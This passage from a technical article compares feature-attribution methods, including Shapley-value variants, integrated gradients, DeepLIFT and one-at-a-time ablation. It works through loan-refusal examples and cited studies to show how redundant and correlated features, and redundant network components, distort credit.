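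| Columns known | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| debt ratio only | 1 | 1 |
| debt grade only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. Under the marginal rule, knowing the grade doesn't change the chance of refusal, because the ratio still comes from a random person and half of the population has a low ratio. Under the conditional rule, refusal is certain because everyone with a poor grade also has a high ratio.

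With marginal filling, the ratio therefore adds 0.5 whether it enters first or second, and the grade adds nothing, so their scores are 0.5 and 0. With conditional filling, whichever column enters first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

The conditional column of the table has the same pattern as case 1, where either fault alone determined the outcome and the second added nothing. The interaction score is also negative, at 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Someone who sees only conditional scores can't tell a lender with two sufficient reasons from a lender with one reason recorded twice.

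Correlation doesn't disturb case 1 itself. Either fault still settles the decision, so both rules split the credit equally.

### One income recorded in three columns

Copies also affect how a feature ranks against its rivals. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the marginal Shapley value is simple. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give it as

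weight × (applicant's value − population average).

Suppose a model adds up risk points, and the lender's file records low income in three identical columns. The applicant is one unit above average on each of these columns and on debt. One version of the model gives each income column a weight of 2, and another gives the first column a weight of 6 and the others 0. Both versions give debt a weight of 4, and debt is independent of income.

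| | Income A | Income B | Income C | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 2, 2, 2: marginal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weights 6, 0, 0: marginal | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Either version: conditional | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Income accounts for 6 of the applicant's 10 points. The first version of the model splits those points across three columns, so debt ranks first. In the second version, income ranks first. The two versions make the same prediction for every real applicant because the three columns never differ, but a notice with room for one reason would name debt under the first version and income under the second.

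The conditional rule gives the same scores for both versions because the first income column to enter always adds the full 6 points, and each income column comes first in a third of the orders. Splitting the credit this way still leaves debt ranked first, and a fourth copy of the income column would lower each income score to 1.5 even if the model ignored that copy. Adding the income scores together restores the 6, but someone has to decide which columns to group.

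The training method often determines which version a lender ends up with, and the choice of method may have nothing to do with lending. Chen and colleagues note that the lasso, a method that pushes many weights to zero, tends to pick single features from a correlated group, while the related elastic net spreads the weight across the group.

Chance can also decide which of two correlated features gets more credit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. If the model is trained 20 times with only the random seed changed, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio first in the other half. The paper reports that rankings changed with retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets.

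They also proved that no method can avoid this entirely. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the trained model, stable if retraining doesn't change it, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. When two features are correlated enough that equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, a complete ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can't be stable. In an idealised version of gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, the favoured feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, it is about 2.8 times as large.

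One remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. This suits someone studying the training procedure, but it is less clearly right for an applicant whose rejection was based on one particular model.

### Faithfulness to the model or to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but computed marginal ones, as an approximation that holds if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity. They distinguish the applicant's real circumstances from the numbers fed into the model. Real debts have their own causes and consequences, but the output depends only on the numbers. If a clerk types a different ratio, the grade in the next column doesn't change. Measuring the ratio column's effect on the output therefore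 means fixing that column and drawing values for the others without regard to it, which is the marginal rule.

This view has largely prevailed in software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use the marginal rule by default.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional rule because it gives credit to features the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditional filling still gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They point out that if a company had deliberately kept a sensitive feature out of its model, such scores could lead an auditor to conclude that the model used it.

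Their other complaints are more technical but can matter as much. Suppose nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, debt, or any other value. Any one of these values then singles out the applicant, so the first feature to enter gets the whole difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score, however the model uses it. Counting near matches as matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores varied with how near a match had to be, and they saw no clear way to choose.

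A conditional score can even fall when it ought to rise. In one of their examples, a model computes 100x + y for a population with three equally common combinations of x and y: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For someone with x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but y's conditional score drops from about 16 to about −8. The score depends much more on y's correlation with x than on y's own effect on the output, and everyone with y = 0 has x = 1, while only half of those with y = 1 do.

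*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that the marginal rule runs the model on combinations of values that never occur, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from US census data, where the marginal rule can combine "never married" with "husband". The model has not been trained on such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the problem with two correlated features, where some of the points that the marginal rule uses lie well outside the training data, so the model has to extrapolate.

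In case 4, the whole difference between the marginal scores comes from impossible applicants. For an applicant who is refused with "yes" in both columns, the marginal score of the ratio works out as

0.25 + 0.25 × [ f(high ratio, good grade) − f(low ratio, poor grade) ],

and the grade gets the rest of the 0.5. For the lender in case 4, the bracket is 1 − 0, which gives 0.5 and 0. Now suppose a fitted model's output happened to shoot up to 5 for a high ratio with a good grade. The ratio would score 1.5 and the grade −1, although the model would treat every real applicant exactly as before. Tests on real applicants would never reveal this.

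Still, a clerical error at the bureau can produce a mismatched file, such as a poor grade for an applicant with a low ratio. It then matters a great deal which column the model uses. The marginal rule can be used to find this out, but the conditional rule can't, because the two columns always agree in the data.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both sides are right about different tasks, since some explanations should be true to the model and others true to the data. To test the first kind, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their population averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the ranking by marginal Shapley values.

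That result was close to guaranteed because the model was linear on the log-odds scale, where a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the log-odds would fall if its value were replaced with the average. The test also lets applicants change one column without changing the columns correlated with it. Somebody who really earned more would change all three income columns, which in the first version of the income example would remove 6 points rather than 2.

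For the second kind of explanation, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen from 1,000, plus random noise, then fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by Shapley value. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to informative genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. But an elastic net with marginal filling did about as well and took seconds to fit, while the preparatory calculations for the conditional scores took six hours.

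Chen and colleagues also see a use for the credit that conditional filling gives to features the model doesn't use. In a model of mortality that didn't include body mass index, the index still got a conditional score because it correlated with features such as waist size. An auditor could use the same effect to find out whether a model's output varies with a sensitive feature through its proxies. Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor instead wants to know whether the model uses the feature itself, which is also a reasonable question but needs a separate score.

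The marginal rule seems the better choice for a refusal notice. A notice based on conditional scores could list a debt grade that the lender's model never uses, and the US rules on stating reasons don't allow that. But the marginal rule doesn't solve the problem of the three income columns, so a lender that uses it can still list the reasons in a misleading order.

### Causes and their downstream copies

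Neither rule uses the fact that the bureau computes the grade from the ratio. Frye and colleagues use such facts by dropping the symmetry axiom. Their asymmetric Shapley values use conditional filling and average only over orders in which known causes enter before their effects. In case 4 this leaves a single order, ratio then grade, so the ratio gets 0.5 and the grade gets 0. They argue that when one feature fully determines another, we may well want to give the cause all the credit, which the symmetry axiom forbids.

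The result would be the same if the model read the grade and ignored the ratio. An asymmetric value shows which feature comes first causally, so it can't reveal which column the model uses. Frye and colleagues also allow the opposite order, which favours immediate causes over distant ones and would give the grade 0.5 and the ratio 0 for either model.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the filling rule instead:

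v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here "do" means setting the known features to the applicant's values and letting the real-world consequences follow, as in a structural model. Setting the debt ratio changes the grade, but not the other way around.

| Scores for ratio and grade | Model reads the ratio | Model reads the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
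| Asymmetric, causes first | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

If the model uses the ratio, setting the grade does not affect the decision, so the grade gets no credit. If the model uses the grade, setting either feature makes refusal certain, so the two share the credit. Heskes and colleagues call the grade's share a direct effect and the ratio's an indirect one, because the ratio affects the decision only through the grade. Marginal scores leave out indirect effects. Janzing and colleagues intended this, but Heskes and colleagues consider it the main defect of these scores.

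The causal rule also treats a common cause differently from a chain. If losing a job both raises people's debts and makes them default, then debt and default are correlated, but changing someone's debt wouldn't change their default record. A causal score for debt therefore includes no indirect effect through default, while a conditional score does, because it uses the correlation whatever its cause.

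Heskes and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October 2012 and about 6,200 for one in December, and both days were around 13 °C. Marginal scores were similar for the two days and gave most of the credit to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, as the root cause of the weather, and causal values divided the credit between season and temperature.

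They prefer causal values partly because a small change in assumptions can change asymmetric values a lot. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is on. Each input gets 1/4 when no order is declared. Declaring that the first comes before the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, even if the first input has no effect on the second. The same happens in case 1 with the even population, where declaring that debt comes before default changes the asymmetric scores from 0.125 each to 0.25 for debt and 0 for default, while the causal scores stay at 0.125.

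Both methods require knowledge that the data alone may not supply. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) computes both. Users have to arrange the features in at least a partial causal order, and for causal values they must also specify which groups of features have a hidden common cause. These choices are easy for a grade computed from a ratio but mostly guesswork for debts and defaults.

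Frye and colleagues used a rough order of this kind on the census data, in a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict many of the later features. They suggest using the opposite order to look for discrimination. If a college may fairly consider an applicant's choice of department, that choice enters first, and any credit left for sex must have come through something other than that choice.

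A recent medical study shows how much the assumed order can matter. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) predicted relapse-free survival for 845 patients with colorectal cancer from their genes, tumour stage, age and a few other features. Researchers often judge the value of genetic data by leaving it out and seeing how much worse the predictions get. The study measured this with the C-index, which is the share of pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Leaving out the genes lowered the C-index from 0.754 to 0.731, so by that test the genes hardly matter.

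But the test has the same weakness as the but-for test, because tumour stage carries some of the same information as the genes and can stand in for them once they are removed. The model beat guessing by 0.254, of which ordinary Shapley values with conditional filling credited 0.130 to the genes and 0.091 to tumour stage. When van de Wiel and colleagues required the genes to enter before tumour stage, on the grounds that genetic changes help to cause it, the genes' share rose to 0.173 and tumour stage's fell to 0.062.

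Both calculations used the same model and patients, so the extra 0.043 comes entirely from the assumed order and can't be evidence for it. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting the values causally without further assumptions.

### Setting the context and observing the feature

Correlation can also mislead when the features aren't copies of each other. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, the reading is

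85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate eaten) + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise.

Without noise, a reading of 129 fits either a healthy patient who ate 110 grams or a diabetic patient who ate 10. Once we know the reading, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it explains the high glucose. Conditional Shapley values reflect this, so large breakfasts get a negative score for diabetes. Someone could easily mistake this for evidence that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

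Martin and Haufe keep the average over orders but measure each contribution as

E[ Y | feature, do(others) ] − E[ Y | do(others) ],

where Y is the outcome in the world and "others" are the features that entered earlier. We observe the feature in question, but imagine setting the others by force. If somebody could fix the patient's glucose at 129, the reading would no longer be a sign of anything, and the size of the breakfast would tell us nothing about diabetes. Breakfast therefore scores zero. The glucose reading keeps its positive score, which still takes account of what the patient ate.

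Unlike Heskes and colleagues, they don't set every feature, because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes in this example. Setting them would leave the patient's chance of having diabetes unchanged, so both would score zero.

In a second simulation, conventional Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to protect against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign. Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on measurements of eight proteins with a known causal structure. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target protein on its own. Its conventional Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the positive association.

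cc-Shapley needs a causal diagram with no hidden common causes, and it is currently too slow to use with many features. Its scores also need not add up to the amount being explained. In case 4, with the refusal as the outcome, the ratio adds 0.5 in either order, because setting the grade gives no information about the ratio. The grade adds 0.5 when it enters first and 0 when the ratio is already set. Averaged over the two orders, the ratio scores 0.5 and the grade 0.25, for a total of 0.75 when there is only 0.5 to explain. So cc-Shapley prevents one kind of misleading credit but still gives some credit to a redundant copy.

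### Taking the smallest contribution instead of the average

Someone deciding which features to keep in a dataset may want redundant ones to score zero. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) achieve this by replacing the Shapley average with the minimum contribution over all orders. They illustrate it with a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. Each step adds noise with a variance of 1. A feature's contribution is the additional variance in the outcome that it explains.

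| Order of entry | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once X3 is known, the other two features add nothing, yet the Shapley value credits all three, while the minimum credits only X3. For the same chain, an asymmetric value that puts causes first would use only the top row and give each feature 1, so the three methods differ on whether X3 matters more than X1.

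In principle, you could find the redundant features by checking what each one adds after all the others. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls this "conditional importance", a term unrelated to conditional filling. Zheng and Raskutti argue that estimates of conditional importance can be unreliable when features are strongly correlated, and that checking many feature orders gives steadier results. In simulations with 20 features and a mostly linear rule, MinShap's selections from different samples had an average overlap of 0.98, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.71 for a method that leaves out one feature at a time. With a more complicated rule, the gap was small, at 0.78 against 0.74.

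The minimum identifies redundant features correctly only if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The breakfast example breaks this condition. Breakfast alone gives a doctor no information about diabetes, so its minimum is zero, but it does help once the doctor has the glucose reading. Zheng and Raskutti rule out such cases by assuming that the outcome never influences the features.

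Exact copies are a problem too. In case 4, each column adds nothing once the other has entered, so both have a minimum of zero. A lender that dropped every column with a minimum of zero would drop both the debt ratio and the grade, and so lose the only information that decides the loan.

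## Gradients, path methods and one-at-a-time removal

The scores so far all come from swapping whole values in and out of an application. With a neural network, we can use gradients instead, which take less computation. A single backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every input, whereas removing inputs one at a time takes a separate run for each.

A feature's gradient works as a local but-for test. It measures how fast the output changes when the feature moves slightly and everything else stays fixed, rather than what happens when the feature is removed.

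Gradients require inputs that vary continuously, so we replace the lender's yes-or-no faults with graded ones. Let x1 be the severity of the applicant's debt and x2 the severity of the default, each running from 0 (no fault) to 1 (a full fault). The output runs from 0 (approve) to 1 (refuse). The rule min(1, x1 + x2) matches case 1 in all four rows of its table. The small network from Shrikumar and colleagues computes the same function.

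With both inputs at 1, the sum is 2 and the output is capped at 1. Setting either input to 0 lowers the sum to 1, so the output is still 1. The gradients are also zero, because lowering the sum from 2 to 1.99 doesn't change the output. One-at-a-time removal and gradients therefore give no credit to either feature, even though each was sufficient on its own.

The slope can also fail where the but-for test works. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-feature function min(1, x) with x = 2. Removing the feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so it passes the but-for test, but its slope is zero because the output stops rising at x = 1, an effect called saturation. The slope would also be zero for an applicant whose only fault is a debt far over the limit.

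The slope does better in case 2. The rule max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) matches that case's table, and both its slopes are 1 at (1, 1). So here, two slopes of 0 mean that either feature is enough, and two slopes of 1 mean that both are needed. The Shapley value doesn't distinguish these situations because it gives each feature 1/2 in both.

### Comparing with a reference input

Shrikumar and colleagues propose DeepLIFT, which replaces slopes with differences from a reference input (their name for the baseline). Their network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), and outputs 1 − h.

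| | Reference (0, 0) | Applicant (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Each input accounts for −1 of the −2 in the top row. The hidden unit fell by half as much as the sum feeding into it. DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule uses this ratio instead of the slope at (1, 1), so it passes on half of each input's share, or −1/2. The output is 1 minus the hidden unit, which reverses the sign, so each input ends up with +1/2.

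Rescale can give all the credit to one input even when both are needed, if they differ in size. For min(x1, x2) at (3, 1), it credits only the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues add a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the inputs that push a unit up from those that push it down. It measures each group's effect before and after the other group is added, then averages the two. This is the Shapley value with the two groups as players, and in the min example it gives each input 0.5.

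They tested the rules on simulated DNA. One task was to detect sequences that contained the binding patterns of both the GATA1 and TAL1 proteins. Rescale and methods based on slopes sometimes gave the TAL1 pattern no credit in sequences that had both. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this. When a sequence contained several TAL1 patterns, the credit was spread across them, much as the Shapley value spreads credit over redundant features.

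The paper leaves open how best to pass credit through a "max" operation. This matters for redundancy because the rule in case 1 is the maximum of two yes-or-no features.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues keep the slopes but collect them along the way from the baseline to the input. If x is the input and b the baseline, the integrated gradient of feature i is

(x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ slope_i( b + α(x − b) ) dα.

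As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to the feature along that line, and the bracket in front is how far the feature moved. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and it is the same requirement as the Shapley value's efficiency.

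For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), both features equal α along the line from the baseline to the input. Their sum is 2α, which reaches the cap at α = 1/2. The slope for each feature is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 1/2, and each feature's score is also 1/2.

If the default counts double, the rule becomes min(1, x1 + 2·x2). The sum is then 3α, which reaches the cap at α = 1/3. Until that point the slopes are 1 for the debt and 2 for the default, so their scores are 1/3 and 2/3. Either fault alone is still enough, so the Shapley value still gives 1/2 to each.

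Suppose the lender's risk score is the more severe of the two faults, max(x1, x2), and the applicant is at (1, 0.9). The debt is the more severe fault all along the line, so the score's slope is always 1 with respect to the debt and 0 with respect to the default. Integrated gradients therefore gives the debt all the credit. Under the Shapley value, the debt adds 1 if it enters first and 0.1 if it enters second, so it gets the average, 0.55, and the default gets the other 0.45.

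This applicant's integrated gradients scores can change abruptly. If the debt's severity falls to 0.91, the debt gets 0.91 and the default gets nothing. If it falls to 0.89, the default gets 0.9 and the debt gets nothing, although the risk score has only moved from 0.91 to 0.90. The Shapley scores change much less, from 0.46 to 0.445 for the debt and from 0.45 to 0.455 for the default. At an exact tie, integrated gradients is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that the slopes of max(x1, x2) don't exist anywhere on the line to (1, 1).

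An arbitrarily small change in the input can cause such a jump. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show this with the absolute difference between two inputs, max(x2 − x1, x1 − x2). When x1 is 1, moving x2 from just below 1 to just above it changes the first feature's score from 1 to −1, while the output stays close to zero. They also prove that the scores change gradually if the model's slopes do. The jumps come from sharp corners in the function, which are common in neural networks because many use units like max(0, z).

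People seem to share credit rather than give it all to the top contributor. In Lundberg and Lee's experiment, participants divided $5 among three men who were paid for their best quiz score. Integrated gradients would give the top scorer all $5, but participants most often chose the Shapley split, which gives him $3 and the second-highest scorer $2.

### Paths as orders of arrival

Both methods can be understood as ways of introducing the features. On a graph with debt on the horizontal axis and default on the vertical, a path that runs along the bottom edge and then straight up introduces all of the debt before any of the default. Going up first reverses the order. Adding up the slopes along either path gives each feature exactly what it adds when it enters in that order, as in the Shapley calculation.

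The Shapley value averages over all n! paths that switch on n features one at a time. Integrated gradients uses the diagonal path, along which all the features increase together in proportion. Each entry below gives the scores for x1 and x2, in that order.

| Rule and input | x1 first | x2 first | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
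| min(1, x1 + 2·x2) at (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| max(x1, x2) at (1, 0.9) | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 |
| max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |

The fourth row is the graded version of case 2, and its scores match those in the first row. So integrated gradients gives nonzero scores to the two sufficient faults, whose slopes are zero. But it doesn't distinguish between the two lenders, whereas the plain slope does.

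Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the bottom row, comparing integrated gradients with the Shapley-Shubik method, the cost-sharing version of the Shapley value. They say that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective". One could favor integrated gradients because x1 limits the output, since x2 could fall from 3 to 1 without any effect, or favor equal shares because removing either input brings the output down to 0.

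The Shapley value also faces practical objections. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients needs 20 to 300. Adding features one at a time also creates mixtures of the input and the baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

The diagonal has a similar problem, though. Halfway along it the applicant has half a default, which no real applicant can have. The rules min(1, x1 + x2), min(1, x1 + 2·x2) and max(x1, x2) all agree with case 1 on every applicant who could exist. For the applicant with both faults, integrated gradients gives halves under the first rule and a third and two thirds under the second, and is undefined under the third. The Shapley value gives halves every time because it only uses the model's outputs at the corners, where each feature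 is 0 or 1. With yes-or-no features, the integrated gradients scores therefore depend on the values the model gives between real cases. A scorecard with a hard pass mark is worse still, since the gradient of its decision is zero everywhere except at the pass mark, where it is undefined.

### What the uniqueness axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by argument because they couldn't find a test that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. They claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path, satisfy four axioms. The scores must depend only on the function being computed, a feature that never affects the output must get zero, the scores of a weighted sum of models must be the same weighted sum of their scores, and completeness must hold. They argued that integrated gradients is the only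 path method that treats interchangeable features alike.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found that the claim about path methods is false as stated. It relies on a cost-sharing theorem which assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody's share is negative, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. In one of their counterexamples, the path goes around the unit square before taking the diagonal. The resulting method satisfies the axioms, but for x1·x2² at (1, 1) it gives x1 a score of −2/3 and x2 a score of 5/3, although raising either feature never lowers the output on the square.

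They fix this by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative score if moving the features towards their actual values never lowers the output. For smooth functions, a method satisfies all the axioms if and only if it is an average over paths that never turn back. Both the Shapley value and integrated gradients are such averages, so these axioms can't be used to choose between them.

Further axioms can decide between integrated gradients and the Shapley value. One such axiom, proportionality, requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the features. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (3, 1), either feature alone is enough to bring the output to 1. Proportionality requires credits of 3/4 and 1/4, which integrated gradients gives, and rules out the Shapley value's equal split. People's judgments also lean slightly towards giving larger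 features more credit. Participants in the triangle-counting game put more blame on larger errors even when a smaller one was enough to lose.

It is unclear whether a lender should accept proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that it seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for features of a model. Applying it to debt and default also requires inventing a common unit of severity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer integrated gradients in some settings, such as the function x1¹⁰⁰·x2, where it gives the first feature 100/101 of the credit and the Shapley value gives it half. But they think it unlikely that a single best method exists.

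### Saturation in real networks

How much this matters depends on how often real models saturate, meaning that their output barely responds to small changes in the input. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well on handwritten digits as multiplying each gradient by its input, and took this as a sign that saturation was uncommon there. Results were different for larger image networks.

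In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tracked the output of three networks along the line from a blank image to each of 2,500 photographs. They split each line where the output had made 90% of its total rise, then compared the attribution scores from the two parts.

| Network | Average position of the split (0 = blank, 1 = full image) | Size of scores after the split, relative to before |
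|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 |

So the stretch where the output hardly changes contributes more to the scores than the stretch where it rises. In the toy example min(1, x1 + x2), the flat part contributes nothing, but in a real network the individual pixels still have sizeable slopes there, some positive and some negative. These slopes nearly cancel in the output but not in the scores. Miglani and colleagues found that the scores from this late stretch were noisier and ranked the pixels less well, and suggested leaving them out.

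An image that the network recognises at 28% of full strength contains more evidence than recognition requires. But these measurements fade every pixel together, so they don't show how many redundant features the image has, or whether two separate parts of it would each have been enough.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) proposed weighting each slope by how fast the output is rising at that point on the line. This did better than standard integrated gradients on photographs with three networks. The paper lists completeness among the method's properties, but the scores no longer add up to the output. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the output rises at a rate of 2 over the first half of the line, so each feature scores 1 and the total is 2, while the output is 1. In the graded version of case 2, both lenders also score 1, so the weighting doesn't separate them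 either.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found that integrated gradients worked well on several image networks but ranked pixels almost at random on Swin, a more recent transformer image model. One cause they suggest is that a long flat stretch of the path could dominate the average, which would explain why the method did no better on Swin than multiplying slopes by inputs.

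The other suggestion is that features cancel each other, as with (x1 − x2)² at (1, 1), where both get zero. Cai and colleagues say that averaging over many routes would fix this, and adding noise to the points along the line did improve the results on Swin. But averaging can't fix their example, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. Any complete method that treats the two features alike, including the Shapley value, must therefore give each zero.

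In language models, the problem may instead arise near the all-zero baseline, where the inputs resemble no real text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that gradients there are large enough to dominate the total. In its example, integrated gradients gave too much weight to the early words of a passage and obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered. The paper concludes that the method performs poorly for large language models, but this comparison is a single example.

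### Removing parts of a network one at a time

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use a version of the but-for test. They replace the activity of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between words), with its activity on another input, and see whether the output changes. For example, they might run a model on "The manager", swap in one component's activity from "The managers", and check whether "are" becomes more likely than "is".

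Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that removing one component at a time systematically misses redundant parts. Suppose two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Switching off either one barely changes the third, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither contributes. Mueller also thinks some kinds of behaviour may be stored more redundantly than others, which would bias the omissions towards the parts behind those behaviours.

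Preemption causes a related problem. Some language models contain backup heads, which take over when the main head is switched off. Mueller says that removing components one at a time would find the main head and miss the backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partly for the main head. If it compensates fully, the output doesn't change and the method misses the main head too, just as the but-for test misses Suzy's throw.

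A large network has too many combinations of components to test them all. Mueller suggests searching greedily for groups of components, and also reversing the test by switching on a component that would normally be off. In the loan example, this means adding a fault to a clean application. The Shapley value averages the results of adding and removing, but keeping them separate shows which rule the lender uses.

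Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Effects usually add up, so each part makes some measurable difference. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) came closer to showing it. The paper sorted the connections within language models into groups that behave like "and", "or" and addition. Cutting one connection in an "or" group had little effect on the output, while in an "and" group, cutting one connection did about as much damage as cutting two.

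Redundancy also seems to grow during training. According to *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), removing one essential part soon after an ability forms typically cuts performance to 5% of its normal level, while removing a randomly chosen head leaves it almost unchanged. Later, the network develops redundant copies, and removing a single part stops having an effect. The smallest group whose removal destroys the ability grows from one or two heads in small or early models to three in large, late ones. The paper recommends examining a network shortly after the ability appears.

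Some reports of redundancy are questionable. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, singly and in groups. The joint effect was 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 times the sum for triples. The paper interprets this as evidence that each feature carries a redundant copy. But in case 1, removing either feature alone has no effect and removing both has the full effect, so the joint effect is larger than the sum. Case 2 produces a joint effect smaller than the sum, as the "and" groups did.

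Models do not represent every feature redundantly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four language models use to represent whether something is alive, removed them, and searched again for a backup. It found almost nothing, though the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

### Deletion tests of explanations

The same weakness affects the tests researchers use to choose between attribution methods. A deletion test removes the features an explanation ranks highly and measures how far the output falls. A larger fall is supposed to mean a better explanation.

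Removing one feature at a time marks both faults in case 1 as unimportant. By this test, scores of 1/2 and 1/2 look wrong, and an explanation that gives both faults zero looks perfect. The test can also rank a minor factor above major ones. Suppose the model's output is min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.3·x3, where x1 and x2 are the debt and the default, x3 is a late fee, and the applicant has all three at 1. Removing the fee lowers the output by 0.3, while removing only the debt or only the default doesn't change it. The test would therefore rank the fee first, although it accounts for less than a quarter of the total of 1.3.

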